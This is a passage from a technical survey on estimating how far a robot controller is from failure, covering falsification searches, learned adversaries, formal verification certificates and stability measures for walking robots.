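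The hint helped on four systems and hurt on two. On the cruise control, the search found 110 failures with the hint and 43 without it, but the nearest failure it found with the hint was 25% farther away. The number of failures found is a poor measure of this kind of search. On the water tank, the one-layer search found 300 failures and the plain two-layer search found 54, but the minimum distance was almost the same.

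An upper bound can greatly overestimate how much deviation a policy tolerates. For CarCircle, the one-layer result is 0.143, more than twice the deviation of 0.068 at which the policy already fails. The true distance may be even shorter, because with 100 simulations per deviation, the inner search can easily miss a deviation that causes failure only once in a thousand runs.

### Following the sensitivity of a run

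A search needs far fewer runs if it can calculate the direction to the edge of the failure set. For the braking robot, we get this direction from the slope of the output margin. We treat the slope at the nominal condition as constant, which gives a straight line where the margin would reach zero, and step to the nearest point on that line. Then we recalculate the slope there and repeat. The successive points are 4.00, 3.37, 3.25 and 3.23 units from nominal, so four steps are enough. Structural engineers compute the reliability index the same way.

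Whether a robot recovers from a push is a yes-or-no outcome, so it has no slope. Fisher replaces it with the trajectory sensitivity, which is how much the robot's state at each moment of the run would change if a parameter changed slightly. A simulator can calculate this as it simulates the run.

A ball rolling up a hill shows why this works. If it has almost enough speed to get over, it lingers near the top before rolling back, and a tiny extra push would send it down the other side. Let ε be the distance of a parameter from the recovery boundary, the edge between recovering and not recovering. Near the top, the ball's offset from the balance point starts at *c*ε for some constant *c* and grows as *e*^(λ*t*), where λ measures how quickly the ball tips away. The ball leaves the top when the offset reaches some fixed size *r*, so at that moment

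*c*ε × *e*^(λ*t*) = *r*

and the sensitivity of the offset to ε is

*c* × *e*^(λ*t*) = *r*/ε

The sensitivity grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero, and its reciprocal, ε/*r*, falls to zero in a straight line.

Fisher defines *G* as the reciprocal of the maximum sensitivity over time. Under assumptions that hold for a large class of smooth systems, *G* is positive wherever the system recovers and zero almost everywhere on the recovery boundary. The nearest failure is then the point closest to nominal where *G* = 0, and the search can follow the slope of *G* just as we followed the slope of the output margin. If a step lands where the system no longer recovers, the algorithm halves the step until the system recovers. The final point is therefore on the safe side of the boundary, and confirming the failure takes one more run just beyond it.

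Fisher and Hiskens tested the method on a standard model of a power grid with 312 state variables, after a short circuit that lasted 0.2 s. With one uncertain parameter, the overall load, the search needed three simulations. They then let many parameters vary at once:

| Uncertain quantities | Parameters | Steps | Reported safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads | 38 | 14 | 0.0107 |
| Also how loads respond to voltage | 76 | 31 | 0.0079 |
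| Also controller gains | 86 | 39 | 0.0071 |

They describe the reported margin as the optimal value of their objective, which is half the squared distance. If so, the distances are 0.146, 0.126 and 0.119. Either way, 39 steps is very few for 86 parameters, since testing every combination of one high and one low value for each parameter would take about 8 × 10²⁵ runs. Each step takes a lot of computation, however, because finding the slope of *G* also requires the simulator to calculate second derivatives for every pair of parameters, and 86 parameters make 3,741 pairs.

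The convergence guarantee is only local. Fisher proves that the search reaches the nearest point of the boundary if the nominal condition is close enough to it, but does not establish how close it must be. From farther away, several points on the boundary may each be closer than their neighbours, and the search may converge to one that is not the nearest overall. Fisher and Hiskens write only that their solutions appear to be the closest.

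Their grid also shows that a recovery boundary can have two edges with failures between them. With the controller gains near their usual values, the grid recovers if the loads respond weakly or strongly to voltage, but not if the response is in between. A search that starts on one side of this band may never find how close the other edge is to a different nominal condition.

Robots pose further problems for the method. Fisher's proof assumes smooth dynamics, but a robot's dynamics change abruptly when its foot hits the ground. The grid model also changes abruptly when its controllers reach their limits, and the method worked there even though the proof does not cover that case. The method also handles only one kind of requirement, returning to a resting state, so it could not check whether a robot stops before an obstacle. Fisher mentions a humanoid being pushed as a motivating example, but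 the published tests are on power grids and a pendulum.

Once the search has found the boundary, the same calculation can help explain the failure. *Computing Modes of Instability of Parameterized Nonlinear Systems for Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang and Fisher, 2025) takes runs that barely recover and averages the system's local dynamics while it stays near the balance point. The average shows which combination of states would drive the system away. In one power-grid case, the generator most responsible was far from the short circuit, so an engineer would have been unlikely to guess it.

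### Sampling near the boundary

Kim's method, ROBOGATE, uses only whether each run succeeded, without gradients or an output margin. It maps where success turns into failure across the whole parameter space. The main tests use a hand-written controller on a simulated Franka Panda arm. The eight parameters are friction, the object's mass, size, shape and centre of mass, errors in the joint positions, the number of obstacles and the object's placement.

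In the first stage, Kim spreads 10,000 runs evenly over the space, then divides the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and keeps the bins in which between 30% and 70% of runs succeeded. In the second stage, Kim runs another 10,000 in the region where these bins overlap and reserves 30% of them for heavy objects at low friction, where success falls most steeply. The success rate was 33.3% in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. Each stage took about four and a half hours on one graphics card.

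Kim judges the result by how well a risk model predicts failure from the parameters. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.754 with the first stage alone to 0.780 with both, a small gain that may come from doubling the data. Kim also quotes 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread runs, the same as for the first stage's 10,000, which suggests that nobody measured the larger set separately. The second stage covered 31.1% of the boundary zone, less than the roughly 40% that Kim would expect from even sampling of the same narrowed ranges.

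Unlike a single nearest failure, a map lets an engineer measure the distance from any nominal point without new runs. But that distance depends heavily on which success rate marks the boundary. Kim's formula for friction and mass gives the boundary for 50% success. Kim requires 92% for deployment, and in the same fitted model, reaching that rate takes a friction of 1.09 for the lightest object (0.05 kg) and 1.17 for a 0.2 kg object. Above about 0.25 kg, no friction in the tested range is high enough. Almost every condition therefore counts as a failure at 92%, which leaves hardly any safe region from which to measure a distance.

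The method can also miss small pockets of failure. Suppose a pocket spans one fortieth of the range of each of two parameters. About six of the first 10,000 runs will land in it, but they lower the success rate of their bin by only 0.6 percentage points, which is too little to direct the second stage there. If the pocket spans one fortieth of the range of each of three parameters, the chance that at least one of these runs lands in it is 14%.

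### Adversaries with a shrinking limit

A disturbance that changes at every time step has too many dimensions to sample, so an alternative is to train an adversary, a second policy that learns which disturbances make the controller fail. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for controllers of a four-legged robot in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. The adversary could topple the robot with pushes that random testing had shown to be harmless.

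At every step, the adversary receives the robot's state and picks a push within a set limit. It receives a penalty for each step before the robot fails, and smaller rewards for making the robot tilt, shake or overload its motors. The limit varies at random during training, and the adversary receives its value as an input, so it learns to attack at many strengths. The researchers then lower the limit until the robot withstands the attack. The smallest limit at which the robot still falls is an upper bound on the distance to failure in the maximum norm, which is the size of the strongest push in the sequence.

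The adversary's reward strongly affects which failures it finds. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary with the negative of the walking policy's reward, it learned to make the robot walk badly without making it fall. The walking reward covers many things besides staying upright, such as keeping to the commanded speed, so an adversary can score well by disrupting those instead.

A robot that withstands the attack might still fail against a stronger adversary. Each training run tends to produce one attack strategy, and training again with other rewards uncovers other weaknesses. Shi and colleagues also penalise adversaries whose output changes abruptly, because real sensor errors rarely flip from one extreme to the other at every step. The penalty makes the attacks more realistic but excludes some failures, so it tends to increase the reported distance.

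### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Some newer searches use neither the weighted sum nor two layers. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, keep a Pareto set, which contains every candidate that no other candidate beats on both size and effect. The braking robot's nearest failure, which the weighted sum would never choose, would be in such a set because no smaller deviation brings the output margin down to zero.

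Sohail and colleagues test a small wheeled rover that steers by camera. Their search adds circular patches of noise to the images to change the steering as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible. Each candidate has to work on a set of typical images, because a patch that changes the steering on one image may do nothing on the next. The search also tends to place patches where the network's output is most sensitive to the image. In simulation, a median of 70% of the resulting patches made the rover fail, compared with 54% for an unguided search. However, the search measures changes in steering only on still images, and the patches are tested in closed loop only afterwards. A large change in steering on a still image may be harmless when the rover is driving, and small errors can build up until it leaves its path.

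Other searches need fewer simulations because they learn an approximation of the system that takes little compute to run. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) learns equations of motion from experiments, uses them to calculate an input that should violate the requirement, and then tries that input on the system itself. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) fits a decision tree to past runs and uses it to find the range of inputs where violations are likely, which gives an engineer more information than a single failing input.

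For tests on real robots, where every run takes a person's time, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome of each untested condition and the uncertainty of that prediction. The model helps to choose the next test, and after testing it lists the conditions where it predicts a poor result with high confidence. Such a prediction gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure only when somebody runs the test and the robot fails. All three methods look for failures at any distance, so an engineer who wants the nearest one would still have to add distance to the search.

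### Choosing a search

The main methods differ in what they require and in which failures they tend to miss.

| Search | What it needs | Effort in the published example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep along fixed directions | A way to apply each deviation | A few runs per direction | Failures that need several changes at once |
| Two layers (Zhang and colleagues) | A simulator and an output margin | 10,000 simulations | Closer failures elsewhere, and runs that fail rarely |
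| Trajectory sensitivities (Fisher and Hiskens) | Equations with first and second derivatives | 39 steps for 86 parameters | Closer points on another part of the boundary |
| Boundary sampling (Kim) | A simulator and a pass or fail for each run | 20,000 simulations | Small pockets of failure |
| Learned adversary (Shi and colleagues) | A simulator fast enough for training | One training run per adversary | Strategies it did not learn |

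If an engineer has the equations and the requirement is recovery from a disturbance, few methods work better than trajectory sensitivities. For a learned policy in a simulator with a handful of fixed parameters, the two-layer search is the natural choice, because it looks for the smallest change in those parameters that causes a failure and, unlike trajectory sensitivities, needs no equations or derivatives. An adversary suits disturbances that vary from step to step.

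An engineer can use several methods and keep the smallest distance found, since an extra search can only tighten the bound. Restarting the same search from different points also helps, but many restarts may be needed. If a tenth of all starting points lead to the nearest failure, ten restarts will miss it 35% of the time and thirty will miss it 4% of the time.

Testing two controllers with different searches can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a second CarCircle policy has a true distance of 0.10. If an engineer tested it with the best search and the original policy with the one-layer search, the second would appear less robust, at 0.10 against 0.143, although the original fails at 0.068. Even with the same method and budget for both, the search may suit one controller better.

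### A failure in simulation and a failure on the floor

Most of these bounds apply to the simulated robot. Sohail and colleagues tested a selection of their noise patches on the real rover, and 95% of those that caused a failure in simulation also caused one in reality. But only 67% of the patches that made the real rover fail also did so in simulation, so the smallest change that makes the real robot fail could well be among the third that the simulation missed.

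Kim found a far larger discrepancy between two simulators. GR00T N1.6, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements, succeeded in 97.65% of runs on LIBERO tasks after Kim trained it further on them. In ROBOGATE's simulator, the same model failed in all 68 scenarios, including those with ordinary lighting and standard objects, while the hand-written controller succeeded in all of them. The objects, layout, images and contact physics all differed between the simulators, so the result does not show which difference caused the failures. But the model's distance to failure is positive around LIBERO's nominal condition and negative around ROBOGATE's.

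Some developers now replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network trained to predict the results of a robot's actions. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether such models predict failures accurately. It takes pairs of nearby conditions between which a policy's success rate changes, such as two slightly different positions or angles of an object. It then checks whether the success rate in the world model changes in the same direction and by a similar amount. A world model could predict the average success rate well and still fail this test, and developers who used it to find the nearest failure would then search in the wrong place.

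## Can a controller be proved safe up to a given distance?

A search gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure. A lower bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that no deviation smaller than some size *r* makes the controller violate its requirement. The true distance lies between *r* and the distance to the nearest failure found, and the gap between these bounds is the remaining uncertainty. The small-gain theorem gives such an *r* for linear models, but learned controllers and nonlinear robots need other proofs.

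A proof can cover infinitely many conditions. Suppose we want to prove that the braking robot stops in time under every combination of friction and delay up to *r* units from nominal, using the Euclidean norm and the original units of 0.1 for friction and 0.05 s for delay. All these combinations lie in a box where friction falls and delay grows by at most *r* units each. Less friction and more delay both lengthen the stopping distance, so the worst point in the box is the corner with the lowest friction and the longest delay. If the robot stops in time there, it stops in time everywhere in the box. This argument works up to *r* = 2.37.

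The true distance is 3.23, so the proof covers only about three quarters of it. The corner combines the worst friction with the worst delay, which puts it well outside the circle of radius *r* that the proof needs to cover. We can recover most of the loss by cutting the circle into slices of equal width in friction and drawing a box around each one. Within the circle, the delay can't be long where friction is lowest, so these boxes fit more closely.

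| Slices | Proved safe up to (units, rounded down) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 3.20 |

The sweep in eight directions found a failure at 3.36 units. With the proof from 100 slices, we would know that the distance is between 3.20 and 3.36 even if we couldn't solve the formula.

### Bounding and splitting a neural network

In the braking example we know which corner of the box is worst, but with a neural network nobody knows where the worst point is. A program called a verifier therefore computes a bound that holds everywhere in the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one such verifier works.

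The verifier breaks the calculation, including the network and the robot's equations of motion, into elementary steps such as sums, products and sines. It encloses each curved step between two straight lines, one never above the curve and one never below it. Then it works backwards from the result to the inputs, using whichever line keeps the bound valid at each step. This produces a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the quantity the engineer wants to prove positive. A linear function is lowest at a corner of the box, so its minimum is easy to calculate. If that minimum is above zero, the quantity is proved positive throughout the box.

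If the minimum is below zero, the lines may be too far from the curves. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Between −1 and 1, the best upper line is (*x* + 1)/2, which is 0.5 too high at *x* = 0. If we split the range at zero, ReLU is a straight line on each half and the error disappears. The verifier therefore splits every box where the bound is inconclusive and tries again on the pieces. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

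The verifier usually searches for a counterexample before attempting a proof, since finding one would settle the question. If it finds neither within the time limit, the result is inconclusive. The size at which a verifier times out is therefore not an upper bound on the distance to failure.

The verifier splits only where necessary, but each extra state or parameter can still greatly increase the computation needed for the proof, as it does for a search that tries every combination of values.

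### Proofs for runs of any length

A verifier can bound where the robot might be after each step, but the bounds get looser as the errors add up. A Lyapunov function, an energy-like function *V* of the robot's state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, avoids this problem. The states where *V* is at most some value ρ form a level set. If no disturbance up to *r* can carry the robot out of the level set in one step from any state in the set, no sequence of such disturbances can either, so the verifier has to check only one step. If every state in the level set also meets the requirement, *r* is a lower bound on the distance to failure for all runs that start there.

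The line-following robot from earlier has a short certificate. Its next error is −0.9 times the current error plus a disturbance, and the error must stay within 10 cm. Let *V* be the size of the error and ρ be 10 cm. The next error is then at most 9 cm plus the disturbance, so the robot can never leave the level set if each disturbance is at most 1 cm. As we saw, a disturbance slightly above 1 cm can push it out by alternating in sign, so the lower and upper bounds on the distance to failure are both 1 cm.

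Li and colleagues give a general condition of this kind. If *V* shrinks by at least a fraction κ at every step, apart from what the disturbance adds, the robot stays in the level set as long as the disturbance adds no more than κρ to *V* per step. For the line follower, κ is 0.1 and ρ is 10 cm, so the limit is again 1 cm.

For a more complicated robot, the hard part is finding *V*. A poor choice gives a small *r* even if the controller tolerates far larger disturbances. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) therefore represents *V* partly by a neural network and trains it together with the controller. Training includes a search for states and disturbances that break the conditions of the proof, and corrects the violations it finds. The verifier then checks the result.

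They tested this on a simulated pendulum that a motor must hold upright. The motor is only just strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. In one experiment, a disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque acts on the pendulum. In the other, the torque can differ from the command by up to 25% in any pattern, which includes a motor that is always 25% too strong or too weak. Both limits are fixed, and the aim is to prove safety for as large an area of starting angles and speeds as possible.

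The baseline uses linear matrix inequalities, which are conditions on matrices that standard software can solve in seconds. To apply them, the researchers had to replace the pendulum's sine term and the motor's torque limit each with a wedge between two straight lines. The proof must then hold for every function inside each wedge, including many that don't describe a real pendulum.

| Method | Area with disturbance | Minutes | Area with motor error | Minutes |
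|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Verifier, same controller and *V* | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Verifier, trained *V* | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Verifier, trained *V* and controller | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

With a disturbance, the final area is 78 times the baseline. The verifier had already reached 51 times the baseline with the same controller and the same *V*, so most of the improvement comes from a less conservative proof. Training then enlarged the area by about half. With motor error, the final area is ten times the baseline.

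For the trained controller with a disturbance, Junnarkar and colleagues' search found no counterexample up to an area of 13.1, and their verifier proved 12.5. These areas differ by only about 5%, but they don't show where the pendulum actually starts to fail. The search looks for points where the conditions on *V* break down, and a pendulum that starts at such a point may still recover.

The factor of 78 also describes the area of starting states, not the size of the disturbance tolerated. To find the distance to failure, an engineer would fix the starting states and raise the disturbance limit until the proof failed.

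The system is small, with two states for the pendulum, two for the controller and a network of eight nodes. The proof also leaves out a tiny region around the balance point, where the verifier can't establish a strict inequality. It applies to an approximation of the pendulum that advances in time steps of 0.01 s, so it doesn't cover the approximation error.

Engineers can make a controller easier to verify by using the verifier's bounds in training. These bounds change smoothly enough with the network's weights that training can push them above zero directly. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, a controller trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

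### Planning with room for disturbances

Some controllers calculate a certified margin while they run. A predictive controller uses a model to plan its next actions, carries out only the first, then plans again from the new state. A robust version keeps the plan far enough from every limit to leave room for disturbances. Cai, Abdelghany and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Primal–Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC*, ask how large the disturbances could become before no such plan existed. They start with a set of possible disturbances and multiply it by a number δ. The maximum disturbance radius ρ(*x*) is the largest δ for which the controller can still find a plan from state *x*:

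ρ(*x*) = maximum δ such that *Gz* + *q*δ ≤ *b* + *Hx* for some plan *z*

Each row of this inequality is a limit, for example on position, speed or motor force. The vector *q* gives the margin to leave at each limit per unit of disturbance. The matrices *G* and *H* describe how the plan and the current state affect the limits, and *b* contains their fixed parts.

A cart with a single step to plan shows how to bound the radius from both sides. The cart is at 3 m and must be at 4 m or less after the step. The controller can push it back by at most 1 m, and a disturbance can push it forward by up to δ metres. If the controller does nothing, the cart tolerates a disturbance of 1 m, so the radius is at least 1 m. For an upper bound, let *z* be the planned movement. The limits are 3 + *z* + δ ≤ 4 and −*z* ≤ 1. Adding them cancels *z* and gives δ ≤ 2, so no plan can tolerate more than 2 m, and pushing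 back by the full 1 m reaches that limit.

Similarly, in larger problems, any feasible plan gives a lower bound and any suitable weighted sum of the limits gives an upper bound. Cai and colleagues use these bounds after a disturbance larger than the controller had allowed for. They adjust the old plan and weights in small steps, which narrows the gap between the bounds. Both bounds are valid at every step, so they can stop as soon as the gap is small enough.

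In a model of a cart with position and speed limits, two states equally far from the position limit had radii of 0.00089 and 0.0319, a factor of 36 apart. The distance to the limit, an output margin, does not account for how fast the cart is moving towards that limit.

A larger test used a four-state model of a car's sideways motion at 15 m/s. With plans of 40 steps, the upper and lower bounds on how much of the radius a disturbance had used up typically differed by about 1% of the radius. Calculating the bounds took a median of 2.0 ms, compared with 4.3 ms for solving the full problem again. In hard cases the method was slower than solving again, with a 95th percentile of 10.5 ms compared with 5.4 ms. All these tests were simulations.

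However, a gap of 1% around the radius shows only that the calculation of the radius is accurate, not that we know the distance to failure to within 1%. The calculation assumes a linear model, a fixed rule for correcting deviations from the plan, and a safe region that the plan must reach at its end. A different rule might cope with a larger disturbance, and a robot without a certified plan hasn't necessarily failed, so the radius is a lower bound on the model's distance to failure.

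A neural network can replace the planner when planning takes too long. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) treat the difference between the network's action and the planner's action as a disturbance. If the planner is designed to tolerate a disturbance that large, its guarantee also holds for the network. The proof requires training data that densely cover the state space, as well as known limits on how sharply the robot and both controllers respond to small changes.

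Those limits can make the proof allow for much more error than would occur. If the robot's model can amplify an error by up to 10% per step, the formula allows for 57 times the original one-step error after 20 steps, even if the errors would cancel out. Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four states. On a robot, allowing for the network's errors would leave less margin for pushes or slippery floors.

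### Listing every tolerated change

The decision logic of a machine, such as its operating modes and its responses to buttons, often has a finite number of states. A program can then calculate every deviation the controller tolerates, rather than a single radius. In *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023) describe the environment as a set of states connected by actions. A deviation adds actions that the designer did not expect, such as an operator pressing a key at the wrong moment. Their method lists the largest sets of extra actions under which the machine still meets its requirement.

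Checking every set separately would take too long, because 100 possible extra actions give about 10³⁰ sets. The researchers instead start with an environment where every action can lead from any state to any other. They combine it with the machine and the requirement, then work out which extra actions to forbid so that the combined system can never reach an error. This is the same problem as designing a controller, except that this "controller" restricts the environment. It can't forbid any of the normal environment's actions. Different ways to prevent the error leave different sets of permitted actions, and the program keeps each set that isn't contained in a larger one.

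Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, several of them fatal. A nurse chooses X-rays or electrons, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and fires the beam. For X-rays, a turntable must first move a part called the flattener into the beam. The machine must never fire X-rays without the flattener in place. In the model, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, meet this requirement if the nurse follows the normal procedure.

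The Therac-20 tolerates everything that the Therac-25 does, as well as the following sequence. A nurse selects electrons by mistake, goes back with the up arrow and changes to X-rays. The Therac-20 has a hardware interlock that waits for the flattener. The Therac-25 has none, so a nurse who is quick enough can fire the beam before the turntable has finished moving. When the researchers changed the Therac-25's software to ignore the keyboard between the "beam ready" message and the arrival of the flattener, its tolerated sets became equal to the Therac-20's.

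In this example, one machine is clearly more robust because its tolerated sets include the other's. If two machines each tolerate mistakes that the other does not, neither ranks higher unless an engineer decides how serious each mistake is. A single distance always gives a ranking only because the engineer already made that decision when choosing the units.

The tolerated sets are exact for the model, so there is no gap between a lower and an upper bound. In the worst case, calculation time grows exponentially with system size, but a method that skips redundant cases took less than 5 s on every published example. The largest example was a pump for pain medicine, with 105 controller states and 11 environment states. Meira-Góes and colleagues found that the pump tolerates some changes to the nurse's routine but not being unplugged unexpectedly during treatment.

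Their method considers only extra actions between states already in the model. It doesn't cover new environment states, probabilities, or controllers that see only part of what is happening. It also can't check requirements that something must eventually happen, such as the patient receiving the treatment.

### Checking the model against the running robot

All the certificates so far apply to a model. The proof for the braking robot covers every friction and delay within 3.20 units, but a real robot with a heavy payload could still hit the obstacle, because the formula omits mass. A certificate up to *r* is useful only if we have reason to believe reality differs from the model by less than *r*.

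In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) seek to certify a robustness margin using data from the running robot. A safety filter changes the controller's commands when they would bring the robot too close to danger. The filter uses a barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and falls as it approaches an obstacle. At each step, the filter predicts the next value and leaves a margin *c* in case the prediction is too high. A large *c* makes the robot slow and cautious, but a small one may not cover the prediction errors.

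To test a smaller margin, the program collects evidence against the possibility that, at every step, the prediction error has at least a probability α of exceeding *c*. The evidence starts at 1. With α = 0.1, one version of the rule multiplies it by 1.05 after each step where the error stays within *c* and by 0.55 after each step where it doesn't. If the probability is 10% or more, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The program can therefore check after every step and certify the margin as soon as the evidence reaches 20. Statisticians call this measure an e-value.

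Certification takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds *c*, and each step where it does requires about 12 more steps where it doesn't. Certifying a probability below 0.1%, with the same 5% limit on false certification, takes about 3,000 steps in which the error never exceeds *c*.

A certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some point during the test, and the robot may since have moved somewhere riskier. Trakas and colleagues therefore assume a known limit on how much the risk can rise as the robot moves and conditions change. They also assume that the engineer already knows a margin large enough to be safe everywhere, which the robot uses whenever it has no valid certificate.

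They tested the method in 200 simulated runs of a wheeled robot through a maze, with a permitted risk of 30% per step. With their tightest limit on how fast the risk can rise, the average margin fell to 52% of the safe margin and the journey took 51.3 s instead of 54.4 s. With their loosest limit, the margin fell only to 97%, so most of the benefit depends on how much the engineer knows in advance. They found no run in which the risk exceeded 30%.

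A risk of 30% per step is too high to guarantee a safe journey. The paper's formula for the chance of leaving the safe region at any time reaches 100% within five steps of the earliest possible certificate. With the tightest limit, the barrier function fell faster than the filter allows in 7.4% of steps, though this does not necessarily mean a collision. A useful guarantee for a whole journey would need a much smaller risk per step, and therefore far more data.

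This method certifies how wrong the model is likely to be, whereas the distance to failure is how wrong it could be before the controller fails. An engineer can compare the two if both are in the same units. The test data reflect every source of error that affected the robot, even those nobody thought to list, such as a heavier payload. But they don't cover a wet floor that the robot has not yet crossed, and a sudden spill could make the risk rise faster than the method assumes.

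## What have tests on walking robots found?

A walking robot never comes to rest, so engineers judge it by whether it returns to its normal stride. Long before anyone trained a walking policy, they disagreed about how to measure this. Some measured how quickly a walker recovers from the tiny disturbances in every stride, and others measured the largest push or step it survives. The first measure is much quicker to calculate, so it would be very useful if it predicted the second.

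Most of the evidence comes from simulated walkers without a motor or controller, like those Jin and colleagues used. Bruijn, Meijer and colleagues (2013) note in *Assessing the stability of human locomotion*, a review of measures for people and models, that such walkers survive a step down of at most a few per cent of their leg length. These walkers are also simple enough for a researcher to increase the disturbance until one falls, then check whether a quicker measure would have predicted the result.

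The two abilities may not go together in people either. According to Bruijn and colleagues, someone with weak muscles may work hard to suppress every small wobble because they couldn't recover from a large one, and so would look very stable in ordinary walking.

### Floquet multipliers

To calculate Floquet multipliers, we look at the walker once per stride, for example whenever the same foot lands. In steady walking, its joint angles and speeds are the same every time. After a tiny disturbance they are slightly off, and one stride later

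next deviation = *J* × deviation

where *J* is a matrix that depends on the walker's mechanics. The eigenvalues of *J* are the Floquet multipliers. If they all have a magnitude below 1, tiny disturbances die out, and the multiplier with the largest magnitude shows how slowly the most persistent one does so.

The line-following robot from earlier multiplies its error by −0.9 at each step, so its only multiplier is −0.9. Because the multiplier is negative, the robot overshoots to the other side every time.

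*Swing-Leg Retraction for Limit Cycle Walkers Improves Disturbance Rejection* shows how a designer can use the sign of the dominant multiplier. The study covers a simple simulation, a realistic simulation and a physical prototype of a biped whose swinging leg moves backwards just before it lands. With slow retraction the multiplier is positive and the robot returns gradually to its normal stride, while with fast retraction it is negative and the robot overshoots. The robot recovers from a disturbance in the fewest steps when retraction is mild.

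Floquet multipliers are much less useful for predicting falls. Bruijn and colleagues cite several studies of two- and three-dimensional walking models in which the largest multiplier did not correlate with the model's tendency to fall. The average of the multipliers did no better in a two-dimensional model. One explanation, which they credit to the robotics researchers Hobbelen and Wisse, is that the multiplier gives equal weight to disturbances to every part of the state. The largest multiplier describes the deviation that fades most slowly, which may be harmless even if a faster-fading one trips the walker.

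### The gait sensitivity norm

Hobbelen and Wisse (2007), in *A Disturbance Rejection Measure for Limit Cycle Walkers*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. The engineer chooses a disturbance that could plausibly make the robot fall, such as a step down, and a gait indicator that is closely related to falling, such as the time each step takes. After one disturbance of size *e*, the engineer records how far the indicator strays from its normal value at each step. The gait sensitivity norm is

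√(sum of the squared deviations over all later steps) / *e*

With several indicators, the sum includes all of them. A lower norm means a steadier walker.

If a disturbance moves the line follower by 1 cm, its errors on successive steps are 1, −0.9, 0.81 cm and so on. Their squares add up to 5.26, so the gait sensitivity norm is 2.29. Under constant random noise of 1 cm per step, the same robot's error had a standard deviation of 2.3 cm. The two numbers agree because, for small disturbances, the gait sensitivity norm is an H2 norm with time counted in steps, which measures noise rejection.

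Suppose a second line follower has the same multiplier, but each disturbance moves it only half as far. Its norm is half as large, and it tolerates 2 cm per step where the first tolerates 1 cm. Only the norm reflects this difference. But if we narrow the permitted error from 10 cm to 5 cm, the distance to failure halves while the norm stays the same, because the norm doesn't depend on where failure begins. We should therefore expect the norm to predict the largest survivable disturbance only among walkers that fail at about the same deviation.

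Hobbelen and Wisse tested their norm on a simple walking model, varying the floor slope, the foot radius and the stiffness of a hip spring. The norm's predictions had an average correlation of 93% with the disturbances that the model actually withstood. Calculating the norm was as fast as finding the Floquet multipliers. They also tried the norm on a real two-legged robot.

How well the norm predicts falls depends on the choice of indicator. According to Bruijn and colleagues, it predicted them well in that model only when calculated from stride times. *Assessment of gait sensitivity norm as a predictor of risk of falling* (Mohamed Thangal, Talaty and Balasubramanian, 2013) tested the norm on a model with simulated muscles and nerves. The correlation changed with both the indicator and the point in the stride chosen, and was statistically significant for some indicators at the point where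 they varied most. An engineer who doesn't yet know how a robot falls could easily pick the wrong indicators.

### How well do small disturbances predict large ones?

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with up to 2,800 combinations of slope and mass for a walker with pointed feet and 728 combinations of slope and foot radius for one with round feet. Several measures based on tiny disturbances worked well for the pointed feet but not for the round ones. By one of these measures, the round-footed designs that looked less stable tended to survive larger disturbances. They also tried the product of all the Floquet multipliers, because the largest alone was known to be a poor guide, but the product also predicted poorly for round feet.

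The best predictor was the measure taken at the instant the foot lands. For round feet, its rank correlation with the largest survivable step was −0.80, so it put about 90% of pairs of designs in the right order. For pushes and pulls, the correlation was −0.69, or about 84% of pairs. Jin and colleagues would call a measure truly promising for people only if its correlation was at least 0.9 in magnitude.

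They also described the same pointed-foot walker in two ways, once with the speeds of its legs and once with their momenta. This changed most of the measures, although the walker still fell under exactly the same disturbances. The distance to failure does not depend on which description is used.

Their measure, however, adds the largest survivable step up to the largest survivable step down, whereas the distance to the nearest failure depends only on the smaller of the two. A walker that survives 9 mm down and 1 mm up would score the same as one that survives 5 mm either way, but its nearest failure is five times closer.

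Measuring the largest survivable disturbance directly is slow outside a simulator. Bruijn and colleagues point out that this limit probably depends on the direction of the push and the moment in the stride. The limit is also unlikely to be sharp, because a person may recover from a push once and fall the next time. They suggest applying the same disturbance to everyone and counting the falls. This is much more practical, but it measures the failure rate at only one disturbance size. Tests of learned walking policies now use both approaches.

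### The ETH Zurich quadruped

In 2024, Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich looked for the smallest disturbance that makes a learned walking policy fail, and their work included tests on a real robot. They used the learned adversary described earlier to attack two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

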